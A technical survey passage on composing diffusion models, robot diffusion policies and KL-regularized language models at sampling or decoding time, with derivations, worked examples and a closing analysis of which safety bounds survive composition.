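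For example, the Gaussians N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, have the normalized product N(0, 1/2). Adding noise of variance 1 to this product gives N(0, 3/2). Adding the same noise to each Gaussian first gives N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2). Their normalized product is N(0, 1), which is too narrow. Multiplying the noised densities treats the noise as two independent errors that partly cancel, as they would when combining two measurements of the same quantity. The correct score at this noise level is −2x/3, but the summed score is −x, which pulls samples towards the center 1.5 times as strongly as it should.

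The two scores agree once the noise is gone, but by then the sampler has finished moving. The usual random sampler, if it starts from a very high noise level, produces a final variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2. A deterministic sampler, which follows the scores without adding noise, shrinks the samples almost to a single point.

### Mixtures and guidance

Either-goal composition avoids this problem. To draw from a mixture Σ w_k p_k, one picks component k with probability w_k and draws from it. Adding noise afterwards does not affect which component was picked, so the noised mixture is the mixture of the noised components. Its score is

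∇log p_t(x) = Σ m_k(x) ∇log p_k,t(x), with m_k(x) = w_k p_k,t(x) / Σ w_s p_s,t(x)

These weights have the same form as those in Todorov's control law, with noised densities in place of desirabilities.

The weights match because steering a diffusion towards a final reward is itself a KL-control problem. In classifier guidance, as Du and colleagues describe it, the sampler adds ∇log p_t(y|x) to the score, where p_t(y|x) is the probability of label y given the noisy image x. Ordinary denoising serves as the passive dynamics, and the finished image x₀ incurs a final cost of −log p(y|x₀). The desirability z of a noisy image is then the average of p(y|x₀) over all the ways ordinary denoising could finish it, which is p_t(y|x). Todorov's optimal control is proportional to ∇z/z = ∇log z, which is the guidance term. The density of label y's images at noise level t is p_t(x) times z, up to a constant,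 and the factor p_t(x) cancels from the mixture weights. For two labels together, the correct desirability is the average of p(y₁|x₀) p(y₂|x₀), but adding the two guidance terms uses the product of the separate averages. If half the ways to finish a noisy image show a dog, the other half show a horse and none show both, this product is 1/4, while the correct value is 0.

The mixture formula requires the densities, but a diffusion model supplies only scores. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) introduces SuperDiff, a method that keeps a running estimate of each sample's log density under every model. The estimate uses only scores that the sampler already computes.

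One test used two models, one trained on each half of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, the separate models scored 13.5 and 15.3, the SuperDiff mixture scored 4.0, and a single model trained on all ten classes scored 3.5. Picking one of the two models at random for each image also scored 4.0, as expected, since this also samples from the mixture.

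SuperDiff worked better when its weights favored the stronger of two protein generators. A structure counts as designable if a separate folding model recovers nearly the same shape. On their own, the stronger generator produced designable structures 93% of the time and the weaker one 39%. Averaging their scores gave 74%, and weighting the mixture toward the stronger generator gave 98%.

SuperDiff's "and" looks for points with equal density under both models, which is not the same as sampling from the product. In the Gaussian example, only x = 0 qualifies. Points that are equally unlikely under both models also qualify. On 20 pairs of concepts, such as a sunflower and a lemon, the method still represented the weaker concept better than averaging the models' scores did. Its images got 39.9 on an automatic question-answering test, against 32.5 for averaging and 27.6 for a single prompt that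 mentioned both concepts.

### Correcting the samples

The summed score is the score of the product of the noised densities, and this product approaches the desired one as the noise disappears. In the Gaussian example, the product is N(0, (1+t)/2) when the noise has variance t, and it becomes N(0, 1/2) when t reaches 0. Du and colleagues therefore run Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that includes Langevin dynamics, at each noise level until the samples have roughly settled into that level's distribution. Then they lower the noise and repeat.

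Finite steps introduce some error, which an accept-or-reject test can remove. The test compares the density before and after each move, so a score alone is not enough. Du and colleagues therefore trained networks that output an energy and differentiated it to get the score. The table compares the ordinary sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC in which samples have momentum.

| Test | Ordinary sampler, score network | MCMC, score network | MCMC with accept-or-reject, energy network |
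|---|---|---|---|
| Five CLEVR objects all in the right place | 57.4% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| Classifier recognizes the intended ImageNet class | 18.6% | 89.9% | 94.6% |

The ImageNet test combined a separate classifier with a diffusion model trained without labels. In a two-dimensional test, Du and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came only from extra computation. They gave an ordinary diffusion model enough additional denoising steps to match the computation used by MCMC. The average log-likelihood of its samples rose from about −6 to −2.9, while Langevin dynamics reached 1.8, so extra denoising steps alone did not account for the improvement. But MCMC can make sampling five times slower, and an energy network doubles the memory and computation again.

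Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the ordinary denoising steps and correct for their error with weights. They run a batch of samples side by side, give each one a weight that changes as it moves, and regularly copy heavy samples and discard light ones. For a plain product, leaving out terms that are the same for every sample, the log-weight changes at the rate

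σ² ∇log p₁,t(x) · ∇log p₂,t(x)

where σ is the strength of the sampler's noise. A sample gains weight where the two scores point the same way and loses weight where they oppose each other. In the Gaussian example, the inner product is (x² − 1)/(1+t)², so samples far from the center gain weight, which widens the final distribution from a variance of 1/3 to the correct 1/2.

If the sampler averages the two scores instead of adding them, the log-weight falls at a rate of σ²/8 times the squared distance between the scores. This rate is half the Rényi divergence between the steps that the two samplers would take, the same divergence that makes averaged soft Q-functions too optimistic. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the divergence is the same everywhere, so averaging the scores needs no correction.

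Skreta and colleagues tested the weights on guided image generation with eight prompts, each describing two objects in two colors. Ordinary guidance scored 0.16 on GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image matches its prompt, and the corrected sampler scored 0.27. However, the corrected sampler ran 64 candidates for every image it kept, while ordinary guidance had no extra candidates to choose from, so the additional computation may explain part of the difference. The weights were also so uneven that each batch collapsed to nearly identical copies of one image. Damping the weights preserved some variety and gave a score of 0.28.

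In a second test, Skreta and colleagues generated molecules meant to bind to two proteins at once, for 14 pairs of proteins. They multiplied each molecule's two docking scores, which are computed estimates of how well it binds. On average, this figure was 64.3 with averaged diffusion scores, 68.1 with a sharpened version of the product distribution, and 75.5 when they added the weights. The standard deviations were around 20, and the molecules became somewhat less diverse.

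### When plain addition is enough

Even without sampling errors, the product may be the wrong target. Suppose one model generates scenes with a single object at the lower left, and another generates scenes with a single object at the upper right. Neither ever produces two objects, so their product gives zero probability to a scene with both. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, therefore propose a different target, called projective composition. The designer specifies which feature each model should control, such as the contents of one corner, and each feature must have the same distribution in the composition as in its own model.

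Their construction starts from a background distribution p_b and adds what each component changes:

∇log p_b + Σ ( ∇log p_i − ∇log p_b )

They prove that the ordinary sampler produces a correct projective composition if each component changes only its own set of coordinates, no two sets overlap, and the sets are independent of each other and of the remaining coordinates. For example, the background could be a standard Gaussian in the plane, with one component moving its mean to (3, 0) and the other moving it to (0, 2). The formula then gives a Gaussian centered at (3, 2) and stays correct at every noise level because the noise affects each coordinate separately.

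Whether components combine successfully also depends on the choice of background. Bradley and colleagues tried to place up to nine objects by combining models, each trained on scenes with one object in a fixed position. With an empty scene as the background, this worked for several objects but got worse as more were added, partly because objects cast shadows and block each other. When the background was a scene with one object in a random position, the same models failed, often producing no objects at all. This second choice follows the formula of Liu and colleagues, but their training scenes contained up to five objects. The other objects in such scenes act roughly like an independent background, which helps to explain why their method worked.

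Few concepts correspond to separate sets of pixels. An oil-painting style, for instance, affects the whole image. Bradley and colleagues prove that the formula still defines the right distribution if some smooth, reversible change of coordinates would separate the features, even if the change is unknown. But the ordinary sampler is guaranteed to work only if the change is a rotation or reflection. In one experiment, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, gray, green or red ones. The theorem covers all these pairs, but only the successful ones differ from the gray background in roughly separate color channels.

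Samplers that add Langevin-style corrections also failed on the difficult colors. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this may be because the composition changes abruptly as the noise decreases, even though its components change smoothly, which leaves the sampler no gradual path to follow. They prove that a composition can behave this way. MCMC at each noise level therefore has the right target but may not reach it in a practical number of steps.

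### Robot policies

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of robot actions from the robot's current observations. The robot carries out some or all of these actions, and then the policy generates a new sequence. Even a perfect sampler for the product of two such policies would correct only the errors within each sequence. Like averaged soft Q-functions, the product still doesn't account for how much the policies will disagree later.

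Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PoCo*, add the scores of policies trained on different kinds of data. They tested a real robot arm with a hammer in 20 trials per policy, varying the positions of objects and tools, adding distracting objects, and using unfamiliar objects. A policy trained on videos of people succeeded in 15% of trials, one trained on data from the robot in 50%, and the combination of the two in 65%. A policy trained in simulation succeeded in 90%, and combining it with the robot-data policy raised this to 100%. All these policies had the same goal, so adding their scores pooled evidence about that goal rather than balancing separate goals.

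Wang and colleagues also added the gradient of a cost for leaving the permitted workspace. In simulation, this reduced the average violation from 0.030 to 0.022 but also lowered the success rate from 70% to 67%. A cost for jerky movement made the motion smoother but increased the workspace violation to 0.038. Adding a cost therefore makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, and improving one objective can worsen another.

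Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, also combine policies for the same task, but take a weighted average of their scores. If both scores estimate the same ideal score with different errors, the best weighted average is at least as accurate as either one. Cao and colleagues choose the weight by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measuring how often the robot succeeds. On four simulated tasks, the largest gain over the better of the two original policies was 7.6 percentage points, from 78.8% to 86.4%. On a real robot, the combined policy placed bottles in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 7 and 11 for the original policies. It hung a mug in 7 trials, compared with 5 and 6, and cleaned a table in 14, compared with 12 and 7. The simulated results appear to use the best weight found in the search, which slightly favors the combined policy because the best of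 several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

The weights matter most when one policy is poor. In a simulated hammering task, a policy using point clouds succeeded 76% of the time and one using camera images never succeeded. Combining them with a weight of only 0.1 on the second policy reduced the success rate to 61%. Cao and colleagues also tried SuperDiff's "and" and "or" operators. For one pair of policies that averaged 39% and 30% on their own, "and" gave 65% and "or" gave 64%, while a weighted average gave 41%. Since the two opposite operators helped almost equally, the gain probably has little to do with their logical meaning.

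Averaging scores can also fail. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) tests robots that generate images of a plan and then work out the actions that would produce them. On 100 manipulation tasks, most of them combinations absent from training, a baseline that averages scores failed almost every time. Its images were often blurred or unrealistic, and the model that had to turn them into actions could not use them.

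*Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel et al., 2026) gives an error bound for adding scores and tests it on a simulated racing drone. Each task combines a track with a gate size. The combined score is the sum of a score that depends on neither, a correction for the track and a correction for the gate size. This sum is exact if the track and gate size are independent given the observation and the action. Let g be the logarithm of the ratio of their true joint conditional probability to the product of their separate conditional probabilities. The error in the combined score is the gradient of g with respect to the action. If g stays between −G and G and its curvature never exceeds M, the error is at most 2√(GM), because a function that stays within narrow limits and bends slowly cannot be steep anywhere. The bound also covers combinations of track and gate size that never appeared in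 training.

Mitra and colleagues trained one network for all the scores, randomly hiding the track or the gate size so that it learned the effect of each separately. When the training data covered the combinations densely, the drone passed 26 of 30 gates (87%) on new combinations. With separately trained networks and the same addition rule, it passed 10%. When they made the expert's flying depend on the track and gate size jointly, the success rate of the combined score fell from 87% to 37%. The shared network was unaffected by this change when it was given both factors at once, with no scores added. Used this way, it also did slightly better than the combined score with dense coverage and clearly better with sparse coverage. Mitra and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the shared training and not from the addition.

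They also convert the bound on the score into a bound on the drone's path. If the assumptions hold, the drone is guaranteed to stay inside a tube around a reference flight. But the tube was wider than the gates allowed, so the bound could not guarantee that the drone would pass through them.

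## Combining KL-regularized language models at decoding time

A language model also builds its output in small steps, drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Combining two models' distributions at every step is easy, but as with diffusion scores, it generally gives the wrong distribution over finished texts. Because text generation closely fits the theory of KL control, there is an exact formula for what this method leaves out.

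### Writing as a control problem

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. As *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes, each action appends the chosen token to the state, so it has only one possible outcome. The reward is usually undiscounted and comes at the end, when a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or an automatic check scores the complete response. Developers commonly fine-tune with a KL penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. These are the conditions of the log-sum-exp theorem for soft Q-functions, with β as the temperature.

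For a prompt x and a complete response y, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To write such a response token by token, the model needs the soft value of every prefix s, meaning the prompt and the beginning of a response:

V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | s ]

The average is over all the ways the reference model could finish the text. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this formula, which is Todorov's path-integral representation with exp(V/β) as the desirability. The optimal probability of a token is its reference probability times exp((V(s') − V(s))/β), where s is the current prefix and s' is the prefix after adding the token.

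When we multiply these factors along a text, the intermediate values cancel. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses this to show that the log of π*(s)/π_ref(s) equals the soft value of the prefix s divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. We can therefore compute the soft values for a perfectly tuned model's reward, up to such a constant, by comparing the model's probabilities with the reference model's.

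### Two ways to combine rewards

Suppose two models π₁ and π₂ are optimal for the rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same reference model and the same β. If either goal will do, the combined reward is

r = β log( w₁ exp(r₁/β) + w₂ exp(r₂/β) )

Multiplying exp(r/β) by π_ref gives w₁Z₁π₁ + w₂Z₂π₂, so the optimal model is exactly a mixture of the two tuned ones. To sample from it, one picks a tuned model at random, with probability proportional to w_k Z_k(x), and generates the whole response with it. Z_k(x) can't be computed from the tuned models alone. Leaving it out of the probabilities has the same effect as subtracting β log Z_k(x) from each reward, which changes how much each goal counts on a given prompt.

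This mixture's next-token probabilities are a weighted average of the models' own, and the weights shift after each token towards the model that gave the text so far a higher probability, just as Todorov's mixture weights change with the state. Fixed weights give a different distribution. If one model always writes "yes, yes" and the other "no, no", fixed equal weights produce "yes, no" a quarter of the time.

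For both goals together, the reward is r₁ + r₂, and the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) π₂(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Dividing by π_ref removes the second copy of the reference model. If the reward is instead a weighted average, the weights sum to one, so the reference model cancels and leaves π₁^w₁ π₂^w₂. Both formulas are exact when choosing a whole response is treated as a single choice. But normalizing would then require a sum over far too many possible responses, so practical methods apply the formula and normalize one token at a time.

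### Two letters

Suppose every text consists of two letters, each a or b, and the reference model is uniform. Both tuned models pick the first letter to be a or b with probability 0.5 each. If the first letter is a, the second is also a with probability 0.9 under model 1 and 0.1 under model 2. If the first letter is b, both models pick the second letter to be a or b with probability 0.5 each.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Exact product | Token by token |
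|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The exact product starts with "a" about 26% of the time, because any text that starts with "a" is likely under one model and unlikely under the other. The token-by-token product starts with "a" 50% of the time, because neither model favors a particular first letter and they disagree only on the second, when the first can no longer be changed. With β = 1 and rewards r_k = log(π_k/π_ref), the token-by-token product has an expected reward of −0.51 after subtracting the KL penalty, while the optimum is −0.39.

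The correct first step multiplies each letter's probability by how well the models agree afterwards. After a, this factor is 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36, and after b it is 1. The probability of starting with a is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26%. For a general prefix s, the factor is the sum of π₁π₂/π_ref over all completions, which equals

exp( (V(s) − V₁(s) − V₂(s)) / β )

The two models contain V₁ and V₂, but not V, the soft value of the prefix for the combined reward. Averaging soft Q-functions leaves out the same term, which Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction supplies.

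Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this error in real text in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave the small model GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions likely under both. The token-by-token product favored generic completions such as "a great guy", because words like "a" are likely to come first after either prompt. The whole-text product gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the probabilities from a prompt asking for a favorite physicist and author, compared with 0.090 (not statistically significant) for the token-by-token scores.

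### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless use the token-by-token rule in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, and it often works well. Their method, multi-objective decoding, runs all the tuned models side by side and picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. A user can change the weights without further training, whereas training on the combined reward requires a new run for each choice of weights.

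One test used Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on the three goals, multi-objective decoding scored 12.8% higher overall than averaging the models' parameters. Training directly on the combined reward gave a better balance between harmlessness and humor. On a summarization task with rewards for quality and faithfulness, multi-objective decoding generally did better than training on the combined reward. On a third task, which balanced better answers against safer ones, multi-objective decoding did slightly worse than a retraining method.

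Shi and colleagues also combined three existing models, one for coding, one for safety and one for general quality. The table shows two of their weightings.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 7 billion parameters | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety, 13 billion | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General quality, 13 billion | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
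| Combined, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Combined, weights 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

Both combinations did better at reasoning than any of the three models, but the one with equal weights scored lower on coding than all three. The theory barely covers this case, because the coding model came from ordinary supervised training, not KL-regularized reward training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

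### Changing the strength of the penalty

The same algebra lets a developer change β after training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal model for penalty β/λ is proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) π^λ, where π is the model tuned with penalty β. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ > 1 gives a model with a weaker penalty than the tuned one. The practical version adds λ times the tuned model's logits, the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities, to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the same interpolation.

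This rule also omits the soft value of the prefix, so Liu and colleagues compared it with models retrained at each penalty. On a summarization task, they tested values of λ from 0.5 to 10 on 1,000 posts, with another language model as judge. The two approaches had similar win rates throughout, and the results for both indicated that the original penalty was too strong. But the realigned and retrained models differed more as λ increased on a second measure, how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability.

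Realignment doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, but it is an efficient way to search for a good penalty before retraining. Tests with realignment suggested that doubling the penalty for the chat model Zephyr-7B would do little harm. Retraining with the doubled penalty confirmed this, as the new model averaged 7.23 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 7.37 for the original. The retrained model was also better at mathematics, a skill that this kind of tuning tends to weaken.

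### Averaging the weights instead

Running several models at once takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon et al., 2023) avoids this by averaging the parameters of the tuned models, which gives a single network that runs at normal speed. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason to expect the averaged network to work well. But if the tuned models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the logits.

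The method depends on two working hypotheses. The first is that, on each reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the tuned models' scores. The second is that varying the averaging weights produces the best available trade-offs between the goals. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, an assumption that is reasonable only if the tuned models stay close together. They therefore start all the training runs from the same pretrained model. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

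In tests with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, averaging the parameters from two training runs did about as well as many runs on different combined rewards. The score was the area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. Parameter averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries and 1.176 on Reddit summaries, while training on the combined rewards scored 0.340 and 1.186.

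Shi and colleagues prove that sometimes no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. They also give an example of how averaging can break a network. An attention layer multiplies two sets of parameters together, so reversing the sign of both does not change its output. But averaging the original parameters with the reversed ones gives zeros. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to produce such a reversal, which helps explain why averaging works in practice without a guarantee.

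### Estimating the missing value

Later methods estimate the value of each prefix. Zhou and colleagues train a separate network to predict the distribution of rewards the reference model would earn from each prefix, which directly gives the soft value for any β. They prove that the method converges to the optimal policy if the network can represent the true distribution. In their experiments, a network with one billion parameters guided a model with 70 billion.

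In one test, success depends almost entirely on the first step. Given a graph with d paths leading out from a center, the model has to write out the path to a given goal. After ordinary pretraining, the model picked the first node at random, so it succeeded only 1/d of the time. Several common fine-tuning methods did no better, while guidance by prefix values was nearly perfect.

However, the soft values for the separate goals are not enough to combine them. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model can finish a prefix in two equally likely ways. For one prefix, the completions receive rewards of (10, 0) and (0, 10) for the two goals. For another, they receive (10, 10) and (0, 0). Each goal has a soft value of 9.3 at both prefixes, but the sum of the rewards has a soft value of 10 at the first prefix and 19.3 at the second. The second is higher because a tuned model could steer towards the completion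 that satisfies both goals. The guiding network therefore has to learn the distribution of the total reward.

Expected rewards do add, as they do for successor features. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) trains one network per goal to predict the expected final reward if the reference model finishes the text. These predictions are only an approximate guide, since both prefixes in the example have an expected total of 10. To improve whichever goal is doing worst, the method samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, finds the least favorable weighting of the goals, and keeps the continuation with the highest value under that weighting.

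Son and colleagues compared this with training on an equal combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores beat the reference model's, with GPT-4o as judge. Their method won 59.1% of the time, and two models trained on both goals won 54.6% and 52.8%. The same guided search with fixed equal weights won 57.6%, so most of the advantage came from the search, not the changing weights. The comparison favors their method somewhat, because it aims at the lower score while the trained models aimed at the average. Their method took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the trained models. A model trained to imitate its responses won 57.9% of the time at normal speed.

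Chan and colleagues correct the token-by-token product with sequential Monte Carlo, which weights, copies and discards candidate texts, as Skreta and colleagues do with diffusion samples. In the two-letter example, half the candidates start with a. At the second letter, their weights fall to 0.36 while the others stay at 1, so candidates starting with a hold the correct 26% of the total weight. As the number of candidates grows, the method converges to the exact whole-text product.

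With only ten candidates, combining two prompts or two models usually gave higher accuracy than using the better one alone, on tasks such as database queries and school mathematics. Multiple-choice questions were the main exception. Taking the product or the minimum of the two probabilities did better than averaging them. Averaging gives a mixture whose expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can never exceed the best member's. These tests did not include a model trained on a combined reward.

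Convergence with unlimited candidates may mean little in practice, because if the models start to disagree only after several hundred tokens, every surviving candidate may already have the wrong opening. Research on sharpening a single model illustrates the difficulty. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples whole texts from p^α, the model's distribution raised to a power, and proves that raising each token's probabilities to that power gives a different distribution. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact correction for each token, which is the average of p^(α−1) over the model's completions. They estimate it from M sampled completions, with a bias that shrinks as 1/M², and report results that match or exceed a standard reinforcement learning method in several settings. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026)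 finds that such samplers miss their target distribution under realistic computing budgets. Good benchmark scores therefore do not show that a sampler has reached its target.

### Imperfect models and rewards

All the exact formulas assume that the tuned models are optimal. Shi and colleagues bound the loss when they are not. If every tuned model's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal, the whole-text product falls short of the optimum by at most 2 exp(C) L, where C limits how far the models are from the reference. A direct argument gives a bound of 2βL, because the shortfall of any policy π is β KL(π||π*), where π* is the optimal policy, and the product's log-probabilities are off by at most 2L after normalization.

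The condition is strict because it covers even responses the models almost never give. An error of 0.01 per token can also add up to 5 over 500 tokens. The bound does not include the error added by decoding token by token.

The weights also may not reflect how much each model influences the result. If model k was tuned with its own penalty β_k, the product maximizes a weighted sum of r_k/β_k, so a model tuned with half the penalty counts twice as much. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes a similar problem with adding up reward models during decoding, where the reward model whose scores vary most can dominate the others whatever its weight. It also warns that the decoder can collapse onto any pattern that a reward model scores too highly. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward depended only on summary length, and the summaries got worse as that reward rose.

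Combining models can make such mistakes more serious. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between two harmless ones, A and B. The first tuned model gives A 98% of the time, and B and the harmful response 1% each. The second gives B 98% of the time, and A and the harmful response 1% each. The product for the sum of the rewards gives the harmful response 72% of the time, and the product for their average gives it 5% of the time. Both reward models wrongly gave the harmful response their highest score, but it stayed rare in each tuned model because the reference model seldom produces it. A and B each score badly with one reward model, so the harmful response has by far the highest combined score.

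Testing each tuned model separately would not reveal this, so developers have to measure the combined model's harmlessness at the weights they intend to use. In Son and colleagues' tests with five goals, guided decoding with equal weights improved performance on the other goals but reduced safety.

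## Which safety properties pass from the parts to the combined controller

As the example of the rare harmful response showed, a combined model can be far less safe than its components. Whether tests of the components still apply to the combination depends on how they are combined and on the kind of safety property:

- a bound on the probability of a bad event, such as a collision
- a ban on certain actions
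- a cap on how far behavior departs from a default, measured by KL divergence or in some other way
- a guarantee that the system stays inside a safe set of states.

Sums of desirability functions preserve all four when every component has the property. Averages, products and switching generally do not.

### From single steps to whole paths

Todorov's theorem describes the composite controller one step at a time. At state x, the controller draws component k with probability m_k(x), takes one step using that component, and then draws again. A short derivation extends this to whole paths.

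The Bellman equation gives G[z](x) = exp(q(x)) z(x), so the optimal law is

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) exp(−q(x)) z(x') / z(x)

Now multiply these probabilities along a path x₀, x₁, …, x_T. Every z between the two ends appears once on top and once below, so it cancels. This leaves

P(path) = P_p(path) exp(−Σ q(x_t)) z(x_T) / z(x₀)

where P_p(path) is the probability of the path under the passive dynamics, and the sum covers every state before the last. Component k has the same formula with z_k in place of z. Substituting z(x_T) = Σ w_k z_k(x_T) therefore gives

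P(path) = Σ m_k(x₀) P_k(path)

The composite produces the same distribution of paths as drawing one component at the start, with probability m_k(x₀) for component k, and following it to the end. Drawing a new component at every step gives the same distribution because m_k(x_t) is the probability, given the path so far, that component k was drawn at the start.

In the corridor with two exits, where the right exit has a cost of ln 2, the weights in the middle are 2/3 for the left-exit controller and 1/3 for the right-exit controller. From the middle, the path straight out on the left has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 under the left-exit controller and 0 under the right-exit controller, so the mixture gives it probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The composite's step probabilities give the same result, 7/12 × 4/7 = 1/3. Over all paths, the composite exits left with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3.

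The same cancellation occurs with soft Q-functions in deterministic environments without discounting, where exp(V/τ) replaces z. This is why the exact either-goal language model can select one tuned model and use it to generate the whole response.

### What a mixture of paths preserves

For any event E that depends only on the path, the identity gives

P(E) = Σ m_k(x₀) P_k(E)

If the weights are non-negative, the composite's collision probability is a weighted average of the components' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If every component collides with probability at most 1%, so does the composite. The same bound applies to other events, such as leaving the safe set at some point or running out of fuel before reaching an exit. The composite also cannot be safer than its safest component, so adding desirability functions does not make up for a hazard that all the components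 share.

An action that no component ever takes has probability zero in the composite. But if only some components avoid an action, the composite may still take that action, because it sometimes follows the other components.

The cap on KL divergence carries over because KL divergence is convex, which means that mixing distributions cannot raise it above the weighted average:

KL(P || P_p) ≤ Σ m_k(x₀) KL(P_k || P_p)

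The left side is the composite's expected total KL cost. In the corridor, starting from the middle, each component has a KL cost of 0.693 and the composite has a KL cost of 0.057. The difference is the information the path gives about which component was drawn. Here the exit identifies the component with certainty.

A stricter cap limits the density ratio of every path, which is the path's probability under the controller divided by its probability under the default. If no component exceeds a ratio of c, neither does their mixture. Each corridor component makes paths to its own exit twice as likely as under the random walk. The composite makes paths to the left exit 4/3 times as likely and paths to the right exit 2/3 times as likely, both below the components' maximum of 2.

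### When the argument breaks down

For a safety bound to carry over to the composite, the components must have the same dynamics and state costs, and the bound must hold for each component from the state where the composite starts. A bound averaged over starting states is not enough. Suppose the system starts in S or T with equal probability. Component 1 crashes 20% of the time from S and never from T, and component 2 does the reverse. Each crashes 10% of the time on average. But if the composite relies mainly on component 1 in S and on component 2 in T, it can crash almost 20% of the time.

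The bound can also fail when weights are negative, as when "exit right" is built by subtracting "exit left" from "either exit". If both exits are free, the desirabilities of "exit left" and "either exit" in the middle of the corridor are 1/2 and 1, so the mixture weights are −1 and 2. The "either exit" controller leaves on the right half the time and the "exit left" controller never does, but the composite always does. If there is a hazard beyond the right exit, the composite reaches it with probability 100%, compared with at most 50% for either of the original controllers.

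Keeping the weights fixed from step to step also fails to produce a mixture of paths. With fixed equal weights, the combination of the "yes, yes" and "no, no" models contradicts itself half the time, although neither model does alone.

Finally, the cancellation requires exact solutions. Suppose a stored desirability function is within 1% of the truth in every state, and the controller normalizes its probabilities at each step. An error can then raise the probability of a transition by a factor of up to 1.01/0.99. These factors multiply along the path, so a bound on an event can loosen by up to

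(1.01/0.99)^T

which is about 7.4 for T = 100. A 1% bound on collisions would become 7.4%. This is a worst case, in which the dangerous transition at every step is overestimated and nearly all the probability belongs to alternatives that are underestimated. If every state has two equally likely next states, the factor is at most 1.01 per step, or 2.7 over 100 steps.

The designer can avoid this accumulation by drawing one component at the start and following it to the end. Errors in z then affect only the choice of component, and the collision probability cannot exceed the highest measured for any component. But the controller no longer changes its choice when something outside the model intervenes, whereas Todorov's simulated arm did change its choice when it was knocked off course.

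### Averages and products

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle. One policy steers left and the other steers right. The vehicle's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle follows a Gaussian distribution centered at −1 under the first policy and 1 under the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The vehicle hits the obstacle if its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens about 16% of the time under either policy or any mixture of the two.

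Averaging the two Q-functions instead gives a Gaussian centered at 0 with the same standard deviation, and the combined policy hits the obstacle 68% of the time. Adding the Q-functions narrows the distribution and raises the collision rate to 84%. More precise component policies make the problem worse. With a standard deviation of 0.25, each policy alone hits the obstacle only 2.3% of the time, but the averaged policy hits it 95% of the time.

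The average is still optimal for the average reward, since there is only one choice to make. But neither reward includes a penalty for hitting the obstacle, and each policy avoids it only because its goal lies to one side. If both rewards included the same penalty, the average reward would include it too. In Haarnoja and colleagues' experiment with the Sawyer arm, one of the two policies had learned to avoid the obstacle, so the combination included this information.

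The example of the two language models with a rare harmful response illustrates what happens to the other properties. The reference model gives that response 0.1% of the time.

| Model | Harmful response | Highest density ratio | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either tuned model | 1% | 10 | 0.64 |
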